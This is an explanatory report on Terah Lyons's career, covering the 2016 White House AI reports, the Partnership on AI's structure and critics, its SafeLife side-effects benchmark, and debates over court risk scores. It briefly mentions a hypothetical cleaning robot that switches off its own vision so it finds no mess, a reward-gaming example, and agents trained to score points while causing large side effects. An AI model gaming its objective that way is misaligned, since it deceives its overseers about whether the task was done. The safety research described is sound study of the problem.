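# Terah Lyons and multistakeholder AI governance, from the White House to the Partnership on AI

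## The 2016 White House reports on artificial intelligence

Terah Lyons is a technology policy specialist who helped run the Obama administration's work on artificial intelligence in 2016, became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI in 2017, and now leads AI policy at JPMorgan Chase. She has long argued that the companies building AI should work out good practice together with academics and civil society organisations (nonprofits such as civil liberties groups). Multistakeholder governance is the usual name for setting rules or good practice through a body made up of these groups and sometimes governments. Her record matters because she spent years trying to make the idea work, while critics held that such bodies mostly serve the companies.

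Lyons studied at Harvard, worked at the Harvard Kennedy School's Center for Public Leadership, and then held a fellowship in Cape Town, South Africa, from Harvard's engineering school. In 2016 she was a policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). After the Obama administration left office in January 2017, she became a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation. From October 2017 to 31 January 2021 she ran the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had announced in September 2016. She then advised the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group and was executive in residence at the investment firm Zetta Venture Partners. She joined JPMorgan Chase in January 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Terah Lyons*.

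Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on policy and budget questions in which science and technology are important. It influences policy through advice and by coordinating the agencies that regulate industry, but has no regulatory role itself. The US Chief Technology Officer works within OSTP. Megan Smith held that post in 2016, with the computer scientist Ed Felten as a deputy and Lyons as a policy adviser. Lyons worked on AI, robotics, drones and automated vehicles, according to the biography attached to her *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018).

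### Five workshops and 161 replies

The White House opened its Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative on 3 May 2016. It set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Social Security Administration. It also announced four public workshops, though OSTP eventually held five. In a podcast, Lyons told the accounting firm EY (2018) that Obama took a personal interest in the work.

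| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject | OSTP's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
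| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, according to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the first of the three reports that followed. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the executive branch coordinates science policy. The workshops' partners from outside government were all universities or research associations. In Pittsburgh, the speakers included a researcher who was first author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about how a cleaning robot might go wrong, for example by switching off its own vision so that it finds no mess. In New York, Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Speakers at several workshops raised the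 risk scores that some judges used in bail and sentencing, and the evidence of racial bias in those scores.

OSTP also issued a public request for information in June, which closed on 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016) published the 161 replies on 6 September. They came from individuals, academics, nonprofits and industry, including DeepMind and Human Rights Watch. This was consultation, which is looser than multistakeholder governance, because officials decided what to write after hearing from outsiders.

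The public comments still shaped the subcommittee's report, which described a general consensus among the commenters that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at this time" and cited the post by Felten and Lyons for it. The commenters wanted agencies to adapt existing rules. But the 161 people and organisations that responded to the government's notice were a small, self-selected sample, probably with a large share of people who already worked on AI. Their agreement shows what that group thought in the summer of 2016, but it is weaker evidence of what the wider public wanted.

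### The three reports

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, made 23 recommendations. It advised officials on how to approach regulating products that contain AI. They should first consider both the risks the AI reduces and those it adds. If existing rules cover a risk, they should then ask whether those rules are adequate or need adapting. If a new requirement would raise costs or slow a useful product, they should look for a lighter one that protects safety and fair competition equally well.

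The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration continued to regulate cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate drones. The aviation agency's rule for small drones, in force from August 2016, allowed widespread commercial flights for the first time, but only for drones under 55 pounds, flying by day, no higher than 400 feet and within the operator's sight. The agency planned to relax those limits as evidence of safe flying built up.

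The subcommittee was firmer about the government's own use of AI. It said that agencies relying on AI for consequential decisions about individuals should verify that the systems work and are fair, and that agencies paying for such systems through grants to states and cities should review the terms of those grants. It also wanted more open government data, more basic research, ethics teaching for computer science students, and a single federal policy on autonomous weapons. It asked industry to keep the government informed of its progress, including the likelihood of reaching major milestones soon, but included no means of enforcing this request.

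The council agreed with private-sector experts that AI that could match people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. It argued that fear of superintelligent machines should have little effect on policy, because the right near-term measures were almost the same whether or not the fear was justified. These measures were to address the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to fund research on later ones. The argument holds only as long as the same measures are right for both near-term and long-term risks.

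Two days after the release, Robohub's review, *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), concluded that the administration had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators. That seems fair, since much of the advice is for agencies to "explore", "consider" or "monitor".

The second report, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), appeared alongside the first and concerns research money. Washington had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. A task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the intelligence agencies' research arm set seven priorities for such spending, with an eye to work that industry was unlikely to fund:

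- long-term research
- collaboration between people and AI systems
- ethical, legal and social questions
- safety and security
- shared datasets
- standards and benchmarks
- the research workforce

It made two recommendations, a framework for coordinating the investment and a study of the workforce. It left regulation alone.

The Executive Office of the President published the third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, on 20 December 2016, in response to the October report's recommendation for a separate study of jobs. The new report drew on two estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had asked AI experts which whole occupations machines could take over, and estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk over a decade or two. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked instead at the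 separate tasks within each job. They judged that most jobs would change rather than disappear, and put 9 per cent at risk.

The president's economists made their own task-based estimate for driving jobs. They took six groups of drivers, with 3.7 million jobs in all, and multiplied the number of jobs in each group by the share they expected automated vehicles to threaten or substantially alter. The share was lower for jobs that involve more than driving. It was 0.3 to 0.4 for school bus drivers, who also look after children, and 0.8 to 1.0 for heavy truck drivers, or between 1.34 and 1.68 million heavy truck jobs. The total for all six groups was between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs, more than half of them in heavy trucking. The economists did not subtract any new jobs that the technology might create, and they warned that the change could take years or decades.

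*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* recommended investing in AI, educating people for future jobs, and helping workers through the transition. The help for workers included stronger unemployment insurance, better job-search assistance and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay workers lose when they have to take a worse-paid job. Most of this meant expanding existing programmes or asking Congress for new ones. The report came out a month before the administration left office, and it described the task as one "for the next Administration and its successors".

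### What Lyons contributed

The October report lists Lyons as executive secretary of the subcommittee that produced it, alongside its co-chairs, Felten and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She and Felten signed the September post on the public's replies and *The Administration’s Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House post that presented the report on 12 October. In the October post, they wrote that industry, civil society and government had to work together on AI. Holdren, the OSTP director, and Smith made the same point in the letter that opens the report, so in 2016 this was the administration's position as much as hers.

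Her link to the other two reports is weaker. The research plan's long lists of officials and contributors do not include her. Staff from five White House offices, including OSTP, produced the jobs report, and five senior officials signed its opening letter. Lyons appears in a footnote to that report as co-author of the September post.

Her biographies differ on how large a role she had. When the Partnership on AI announced her appointment, it credited her with having "co-directed" the initiative and "helped lead" the reports. The biography from her 2018 testimony uses "helped establish and direct", and the Obama Foundation's *Terah Lyons*, for a forum in 2023, uses "co-directed" again. The later MIT Technology Review biography credits her with having "directed" the US government's first AI policy strategy. Such biographies usually come from the subject or an employer, and the earlier wording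 fits the official lists better. Lyons helped run the process and present it to the public, but no source shows that she wrote any of the three reports.

### Truck drivers and care workers

Lyons remained concerned with AI's effect on jobs after she left government. In March 2017 she doubted that the Trump White House was acting on the December report, according to Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017). One of the Partnership's first three working groups covered "AI, Labor, and the Economy." Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit. The labor group dealt with how to spread the gains from AI and limit the disruption to work.

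Lyons gave her own view of automation and jobs in *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Farrar, 2019), a June 2019 interview for Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute. She said the common prediction that automation will end truck driving "may or may not be true". She was interested in who would lose work and where the new work would be. She said that upwards of 90 per cent of US truck drivers are men, while care of the elderly would be one of the most available jobs over the next 10 to 20 years. She thought most of the drivers would probably not move easily into care work of their own accord. An economy could therefore have enough jobs overall and still leave a group of men without work. She concluded that policymakers had to anticipate such shifts and work out how to match the available work to the available skills.

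Lyons offered no evidence on how displaced drivers behave, so that step of the argument is a judgement, though a plausible one. The 2016 economists had also noted that truck drivers earned more than other workers with the same education and might never regain that premium without help to retrain, so pay could keep them out of care work even if they had no objection to the work itself. The economists had named remedies, such as apprenticeships and wage insurance, whereas Lyons in the interview left the problem to policymakers. She did use their phrase "technology is not destiny", a heading in the December report.

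### Later administrations and the shortage of expertise

The research plan lasted the longest of the three. After Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published an update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), which kept all seven strategies and added an eighth. Under Joe Biden, the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) found those strategies broadly valid and added a ninth. Parker, who had led the work on the first plan, served under all three presidents and led work on later updates, as Federal News Network reported when she left government. Research spending was perhaps the easiest part of the 2016 programme for successive administrations to agree on.

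Lyons kept returning to the reports' point about the shortage of people in government who understand the technology. In 2016 the subcommittee advised agencies to bring technical experts into rule-making at senior level, and to borrow them from universities through existing exchange schemes. It also showed how uneven the government's capacity was. The research budget was more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health and $14 million at the Department of Labor, which would have to help any displaced drivers.

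Three years later, Lyons told Farrar that, in her experience as a policymaker, there was a "huge dearth of technical expertise in the policymaking community", and that almost every country had the same problem. She said it was not too late to regulate AI well, but governments would need a lot of work to be ready. In March 2025, Stanford University's AI institute was still urging the White House to give government leaders more technical expertise (Stanford HAI, 2025). Lyons's remarks leave open whether governments should hire technical experts, as the subcommittee proposed, or turn to outside experts, many of whom work for the companies that any rules would bind.

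## How the Partnership on AI was built and how Lyons defended it

The Partnership on AI went further than the White House consultation of 2016, because companies and nonprofits would belong to the same body and write good practice together. It was slow to start. Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that "the six fiercest competitors in the sector" had to agree a memorandum of understanding before they could bring in anyone else. The organisation had 32 partners by October 2017, when it announced her appointment, and admitted 21 more the same day. Seventeen of the new partners came from the nonprofit and academic sectors and four were companies, according to the Partnership.

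### The board, the tenets and the money

Lyons described the design in written testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on 18 April 2018. The Partnership then had more than 50 members, and more than 120 people from member organisations had joined its first three working groups. Each group had one co-chair from a for-profit member and one from a nonprofit, and the board was also split equally between the two. The directors from outside the big companies included people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation, the Association for the Advancement of AI and OpenAI. Because OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, the board was not quite evenly split between AI developers and everyone else.

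The bylaws require the equal split, according to the Partnership on AI's web page *Transparency and Governance*. Directors approve the overall research plan and every new member, but they do not decide a project's conclusions. That rule stops a director from removing an awkward finding. It protects the choice of subjects less, because the companies hold half the seats on the board that approves the plan. Under simple majority voting, the nonprofit directors could not start a programme that every company director opposed.

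Members also accept eight tenets, which include seeking to benefit as many people as possible, listening to the public, supporting open research on AI's effects and making AI systems understandable. One of the more specific commitments is to oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Most of the others use verbs such as "seek" and "strive", so it would be hard to show that a member had broken one. The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018) pointed out that membership carried no legally binding promises. In the hearing's transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), Lyons described working out how developers could put the tenets into practice as a central project for the future.

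Lyons also testified that the Partnership was "not a lobbying organization" and would instead do research that policymakers could use. The distinction is narrow, because the Partnership could still publish recommendations to governments, as it did on visas in 2019.

The founding companies paid for the early years with multi-year grants, and each for-profit partner makes an annual contribution. The main corporate funding goes to general running costs, and companies cannot tie it to a project. Foundations also contributed, and an older version of the Partnership on AI's governance page listed Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan. Luminate gave $1 million in 2018 and $500,000 in 2020, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Partnership on AI*. Untied funding makes it harder for a company to buy a result, but the Partnership still needs companies to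 keep contributing.

### Why Lyons wanted the companies at the table

Lyons based her argument on the fact that a few companies decide how most people encounter AI. A rights group can publish an excellent critique without changing the product. She told VentureBeat that large-scale change needs the most powerful people and institutions "sitting at the table with those who are least empowered". She wanted to reach the engineers and researchers who make daily decisions about AI tools, and stressed that AI researchers, not the companies' communications departments, had founded the Partnership.

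Lyons gave the example of a working group on AI-generated media and disinformation, which had brought social media companies together with the BBC and the New York Times. The group is decent evidence that the Partnership could arrange conversations that others could not, but weaker evidence that those conversations changed any products, because the researchers who attend such meetings may not control what their employers sell.

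Powerful members could also come to dominate the Partnership. Lyons told VentureBeat that companies "can't veto our work" just because it might embarrass them, and the rule that keeps directors out of project findings supports her claim. Her testimony the year before was more careful. She said partners would contribute to the Partnership's decisions "but never individually dictate" them, which does not rule out several companies doing so together. The lack of a veto also had a drawback, because companies that did not have to approve a document had not promised to follow it either. The Partnership's 2019 visa report, for example, carried a notice that it did not represent the views of any specific member.

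A more practical obstacle for nonprofits was that taking part meant a lot of unpaid work. Lyons said it was unreasonable to expect them to turn up without compensation, and in her testimony she promised a programme of support for civil society organisations. In April 2018 that programme was still at an early stage. Such funding lets a small organisation send someone who is well prepared, but it doesn't give that person any power over a company's decisions. If companies provide some of the money, it could also make the recipients a little more reluctant to walk out.

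The argument depends mostly on its last step. Lyons hoped that organisations would "feel compelled to enact these standards" because they were helping to set them. This hope has some basis, since people who have argued over a rule for months understand it and would find it embarrassing to ignore. Lyons claimed only "a measure of accountability" from their participation, and said the Partnership was trying to develop other mechanisms.

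But nothing enforced the standards, and companies that help write a rule can make it easy to follow. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher who testified beside Lyons in 2018, warned against agreeing on "best practices that are not, in fact, anywhere near best practices" and then thinking the work was done. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, favoured light regulation but told the same hearing that concern about government action sometimes "does drive industry to act". If he was right, some of the pressure Lyons expected from participation comes from the threat of a law.

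Later evidence does not settle the matter in Lyons's favour. In July 2026, almost ten years after the Partnership was founded, her successor, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field had enough principles and that "what it lacks is proof" (Partnership on AI, 2026). By proof she meant a verified, shared baseline of good practice. Companies may have followed many of the standards they helped to write, but outsiders cannot easily tell without such a baseline.

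### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspected that bodies like the Partnership mostly served their corporate members through ethics washing, the use of ethics projects to look responsible and avoid binding rules. When VentureBeat put the charge to Lyons, she agreed that there was a risk of the Partnership "being seen as a fig leaf for industry" but argued that this impression was wrong. "All you really have to do is look at it," she said, because its members were inclined to challenge the technology industry's biases.

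In 2019, VentureBeat thought the Partnership had not done much since its launch, or at least less than one might expect from such powerful members. It pointed to two pieces of work from that year: a report calling on courts to suspend their use of risk assessment tools, and a draft project on documenting machine learning systems. Lyons accepted that the Partnership might come to look toothless. She defended it by saying that it had "barely been operational for a year" and that hard things take time, but added that the problem might be too urgent to wait.

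That is a fair excuse for a short list of publications, but it does not answer the half of the charge about binding rules, since even a busy and sincere Partnership could give legislators a reason to wait. Lyons repeated to VentureBeat her view that governments were not ready to make good AI policy. That view supports acting through a body like the Partnership in the meantime, but a company that wanted to delay regulation could use the same argument.

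### Her answers in Congress

At the 2018 hearing Lyons spoke for an organisation whose members disagreed with one another, and her answers reflected this. She was clearest on bias. When the chairman, Will Hurd, asked how to detect it, other witnesses talked about definitions, testing and the shortage of diversity among developers. Lyons said bias can come from the data or from the algorithms, which reflect the people who build them. It can also lie in the outcomes, when a system does outsized harm to vulnerable communities that had no part in developing it. Better data alone would not fix biased outcomes, because an accurate system can still do damage where it should not have been used.

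Hurd later asked about algorithms that predict who will commit a crime, including those that jails use to decide whom to release. Lyons said that the Partnership had not yet formed a position, but that any discussion of such tools had to consider the communities they affect.

Representative Darrell Issa asked whether Congress should create safe harbours, which would limit the legal liability of companies that follow best practices. Shapiro welcomed the idea. Buchanan supported it only if the practices really protected people. Lyons said she had no comments on safe harbours specifically and spoke instead about the need for best practices in general. It was striking that she took no position, because a safe harbour would have given documents like the Partnership's legal force and given companies a strong reason to keep those documents undemanding.

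Hurd also asked about the next technical milestone. Lyons named AI that could handle more general tasks than the narrow systems of the day. She thought it was "probably decades" away, but said the Partnership had no shared forecast. AI of that kind arrived within years. By late 2026, single models handled a wide range of tasks and often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

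### Diversity as a question of power

Lyons treated the lack of diversity in AI as a matter of who gets to decide. In the 2019 interview she called fixing it "step zero", because decisions reflect the people who make them. She applied the same thinking to organisations, where rich companies outmatched small nonprofits, and to individual employees, who had begun organising inside technology companies over the previous two years. She said a conversation about AI ethics that left out power was "impoverished".

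Lyons had voiced this concern before she led the Partnership. Xconomy's October 2017 article *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* quoted an essay in which she warned that badly built AI could harm people who were already marginalised. Under her, the Partnership also began researching diversity and inclusion in the AI industry.

Unlike the usual case for diversity, which is that mixed teams spot more mistakes, this view explains why a company might hear about a mistake and not fix it. It also sets a harder test for the Partnership. Lyons said that power was "equalized in the conversations" it convened, but companies kept control of their products afterward.

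### SafeLife, and room for long-term safety

The Partnership also did its own technical research. It announced Peter Eckersley as director of research in September 2018, and in December 2019 he and his colleague Carroll Wainwright released SafeLife, a test for AI agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. They wanted to know whether an agent that learns to do a job also learns to leave everything else alone. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author had spoken at the White House workshop in Pittsburgh, had identified this problem of side effects as a key topic.

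SafeLife takes place on a grid that follows the rules of John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all others stay as they are. These rules can turn a small disturbance into a large one. An agent moves around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked blue area, one for each unwanted red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Its reward at each step is the change in the board's total value, so it loses points if it undoes its own work.

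In *SafeLife 1.0*, green patterns lie among the goals, and Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) deliberately give the agent no reward for sparing them. Designers can penalise the side effects they think of, but the real world has too many to list, so a safe agent has to avoid the ones nobody mentioned.

To score the damage, they ran each level twice, once with the agent and once without it, and then let each board continue for 1,000 steps. They averaged where the green cells were in each run and calculated the least movement that would turn one average into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score. Moving it a long way adds close to 1, the same as creating or destroying it. They compared against a board with no agent because the patterns also change by themselves, and a before-and-after comparison would count those changes as damage by the agent.

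The benchmark had 100 fixed levels of each type. Some tested whether an agent could work around patterns that stayed still, and others added a source of random new cells. A third type let the agent choose between disturbing random patterns, which grow back, and regular oscillating ones, which do not. The agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained were "performant but not safe", collecting their points but tending to cause large side effects. A simple penalty for making changes produced safe behaviour only in limited cases.

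A grid of 26 by 26 cells is very different from a hospital or a road, so the result mainly demonstrates that competence alone does not make an agent cautious. Other researchers also used the test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used it to try out a method that discourages an agent from changing its ability to pursue an unrelated goal. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also built on it.

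The Partnership supported research on bias and jobs as well as Eckersley's work, and its membership was similarly mixed. The partners who joined in October 2017 included Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, which worked on present harms, and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which worried about much more capable systems. The Partnership's programme on safety-critical AI covered some concerns that both groups shared. In her testimony, Lyons described the programme in terms of healthcare and transport, but she also called for systems "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect.

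Present harms still took up more of the agenda. When Lyons left, the board's chair, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, listed five programmes, one of them about safety. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, Lyons and Horvitz named a database of AI incidents and a project on when to publish risky research as that programme's notable work, but did not list SafeLife.

### Baidu and the visa report

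Lyons wanted the Partnership to be international, but most of its founding money and members were American. In October 2018 the search company Baidu became its first Chinese member. In the Partnership's announcement, Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was "an incomplete conversation". CNN (2018) reported that Baidu joined during a trade war between the United States and China in which technology was central, and that China banned some of the Partnership's other members.

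Baidu had left by June 2020, after less than two years as a member, and the Partnership had no way to make a company stay. Baidu reportedly cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure, but said it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewal, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, which relayed a Wired report. Worsening relations between the US and China may have mattered more than the fee, but Baidu did not give that as its reason.

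Individual researchers also had trouble crossing borders. In September 2019 the Partnership, which by then had more than 90 member organisations in 12 countries, published *Visa Laws, Policies and Practices*. Its main example was a workshop for Black AI researchers at a 2018 conference in Montreal, for which Canada delayed or refused visas for more than half of the invitees from Africa. Officials most often said that applicants might not go home afterwards, or that their letters of recommendation were fraudulent, which they had concluded without checking with the organisers. Another large AI conference chose Ethiopia for 2020 so that African researchers could attend.

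The report's nine recommendations to governments included processing visa applications faster, ending caps on visas for highly skilled people, and judging security risks on specific evidence instead of nationality. It also recommended a visa category for AI experts across groups of countries such as the OECD, and training for officials in the language of new technologies. To protect trade secrets, it recommended better intellectual property law over broad bans on applicants from a particular country.

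GeekWire reported that member organisations had prompted the paper. It is easy to see why they agreed on its recommendations, which would help companies hire and help researchers from poorer countries attend conferences important to their careers. They were reasonable, but nearly all were for governments to carry out, and none would have required a company to give anything up. They are therefore a poor guide to how the Partnership would cope when its members' interests conflicted.

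### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

Finlay, a board member from a Canadian research institute, became acting head when Lyons left in January 2021 and is now chief executive. The Partnership has kept growing, from 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*, to more than 150 partners by July 2026. Its board chair in 2025, Jerremy Holland, was Apple's director of AI research, so the chair again came from one of the companies that first funded the organisation.

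Thirteen partners joined in 2025, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The partner list in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* still includes the ACLU, Article 19 and the AI Now Institute, as well as Lyons's present employer, JPMorgan Chase. Amnesty International is not on the list, nor is Baidu or any other large Chinese AI developer. That year the Partnership also set up a European committee and a committee for businesses that use AI, and published three reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

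Foundations continue to support the Partnership on AI. The MacArthur Foundation granted it $750,000 in 2025, spread over a little more than three years, according to the foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*. Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, added $500,000 in May 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced.

Much of the Partnership's newest work tries to find out what companies do. In 2026 two of its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how much 13 developers of large AI models had improved at disclosing the models' effects, including how people use them and what goes wrong (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). In July the Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record the steps they have taken towards responsible AI, and an annual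 report that will assess those records. The organisations will write their own entries, so the hub's value will depend on how carefully the assessors check them. The public will be able to see the hub from spring 2027.

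## Disputes over court risk scores and facial recognition

The Partnership's members agreed easily about visas but much less about facial recognition and the risk scores that courts use on defendants, because some members thought nobody should use these technologies for certain purposes. Campaigners use the term "red line" for a use that governments should ban regardless of safeguards. A body that seeks consensus can usually agree on some safeguards, but when its members disagree about a red line, it has to side with some of them against others.

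### What the scores do

Courts use statistical risk assessment tools to predict whether a defendant will miss trial or be arrested again. Developers build these tools from records of past defendants, measuring how age, criminal history, questionnaire answers and other features correlated with those outcomes. The tool combines a new defendant's features into a score, which the judge often sees only as a label such as "low", "medium" or "high" risk.

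Two laws drew the Partnership's attention to these tools. California's SB 10, signed in August 2018, would have ended cash bail, the money defendants put up to stay out of jail until trial. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone free automatically, and people accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail. Those arrested for less serious felonies could have argued their case to a judge, who would have had risk scores as a guide, according to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*. The federal First Step Act, also from 2018, required the attorney general to develop a system that sorts federal prisoners into four levels of risk. Many supporters of such tools hoped to reduce incarceration.

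The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* came out on 26 April 2019. The Partnership's staff wrote it with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations. Alice Xiang, a researcher there, told VentureBeat that they had started with criminal justice because people's liberty was at stake.

### Ten requirements

The report set ten minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, in three groups.

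| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Data and statistics | Train the tool on data that measure what it should predict; measure and reduce bias; keep different predictions separate |
| People who use the scores | Make predictions easy to interpret; show how uncertain they are; train the users |
| Public control | Match the tool to public policy goals; open its design and data to researchers; keep records so that defendants can challenge a score; audit the tool once it is in use |

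The requirement about training data is the hardest to meet. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records mostly show whom the police arrested. For example, two groups of 100 people might each include 20 offenders. If the police arrest 30 per cent of the offenders in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, and nobody else, the data will show 6 offenders in the first group and 12 in the second. A score trained on those data would rate the second group as twice as risky, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

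Developers usually test a score by checking its predictions against records they held back, but this would not reveal the error because those records contain the same skewed arrests. Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem either, because other answers, such as whether a defendant's friends have ever been arrested, can still indicate race.

Anyone who knew the arrest rates could correct the figures by dividing 6 by 0.3 and 12 by 0.6, which gives 20 both times. In practice, researchers would have to estimate the rates, and the Partnership suggested using surveys of crime victims or surveys in which people report their own offences. Researchers would also need an accepted way to check the correction. The Partnership knew of no tool that made this kind of correction, and some of its experts doubted that anyone could collect good enough data.

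Even with perfect data, developers would have to choose between definitions of fairness. One requires a score to mean the same chance of rearrest in every group. Another requires people who are not rearrested to have the same chance of a high score, whatever their group. A tool usually cannot meet both. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, a "high" score means a 60 per cent chance of rearrest and a "low" score means 10 per cent, but 10 people score high in the first group and 30 in the second. In the first group, 85 people are not rearrested, and 4 of them, about 5 per cent, scored high. In the second, 75 are not rearrested, and 12 of them, or 16 per cent, scored high. The scores mean the same thing in both groups, but people in the second group who are not rearrested are over three times as likely to have scored high. The Partnership treated the choice between definitions as a matter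 of law, policy and ethics as well as statistics.

Judges can also misread a sound score. Someone who sees the top mark on a five-point scale might assume a risk of at least 80 per cent, but the Partnership cited a study of one tool in which only 35 per cent of defendants at the top level missed trial or were rearrested. A stated risk of 60 per cent is of little use if the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. A single score that combines missed court dates with new arrests also makes it harder for a court to choose the right response, since a defendant who has no way to get to court may need transport more than detention.

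### What the Partnership concluded

The Partnership did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the press release for the report, advised policymakers either to avoid the tools altogether when deciding whom to jail or to find ways to meet the requirements. An overwhelming majority of the experts the Partnership consulted thought the tools were not ready for such decisions.

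The members did not agree on whether a better tool could ever justify holding someone without an individual hearing. Peter Eckersley, the research director, who had helped convene the contributors, wrote on his web page about the report that they agreed on the requirements but not on whether courts should ever use such systems. The report left open the possibility of repairing the tools and suggested that it might be reasonable to use them to release more people automatically, so VentureBeat went too far when it later wrote that the Partnership had opposed using algorithms before trial.

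The Partnership also discussed whether courts should ask if a risk score is fairer than their judges or if it is better than other possible reforms. It reported that people in all of its discussions widely preferred the second comparison. This is a harder test, because a flawed score might improve on cash bail and still do less good than text messages that remind defendants of their court dates.

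### The objection from the MIT Media Lab

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a Partnership member, had objected to an earlier text. Ochigame wrote in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) that the Partnership's staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to a statement on SB 10 for the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts. Ochigame and three colleagues raised serious objections that December.

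The researchers did not want courts to use these tools at all, and they thought the draft treated a question of justice as a technical one. A list of demands for better data, training and audits implies that a tool that met them would be acceptable. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft seemed to "validate the use of RA" (risk assessment).

They also complained that nonprofits lent the Partnership legitimacy without getting power in return. A colleague wrote that "neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI". This was wrong about the board, where nonprofit directors held half the seats and one came from the ACLU, but board seats do not show who shaped a particular draft. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, privately told a hedge fund manager that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say" against pretrial risk scores. Ochigame urged Ito to leave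 the Partnership, but the lab remained a member.

Ochigame acknowledged that the staff changed the final text to add that many experts believe nobody can justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and argued that it was easy to make because none of the Partnership's major companies sold pretrial tools.

The sentence is in the April press release, and it is mild, but the report went further. In it, the Partnership itself recommended that courts not detain people on these scores alone, and asked whether courts may ever judge one person on data about others. It also warned that officials might set standards "with the aim of being easy to meet" and keep using the tools without considering other reforms, which is close to what the Media Lab researchers feared. The charge of treating justice as a technical matter therefore fits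 the draft, as Ochigame describes it, better than the published report. It is unclear how much the objectors contributed to the difference, because dozens of organisations commented and 115 civil rights and technology groups had already called publicly for hearings before any detention.

The worry about legitimacy has better support. Four days after the report, Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind a widely used tool called the Public Safety Assessment, published its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), which agreed with the report's principles and welcomed the Partnership to the work of reform. A backer of the tools could evidently read ten largely unmet requirements as a list of improvements to make. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, was more pessimistic, saying in the Partnership's own press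 release that no US jurisdiction he knew of was close to meeting them. The report supported both readings because it offered policymakers both options.

In June 2019, Ochigame and Ito also signed a statement outside the Partnership, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). The signatories used much of the same evidence about skewed arrests. They added that, in the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, 92 per cent of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime before trial. They concluded that technical fixes could not solve these problems and recommended other reforms. Statistical arguments can therefore lead to a red line, but the signatories could draw one because they all agreed with it, whereas the Partnership had to write for members who did not.

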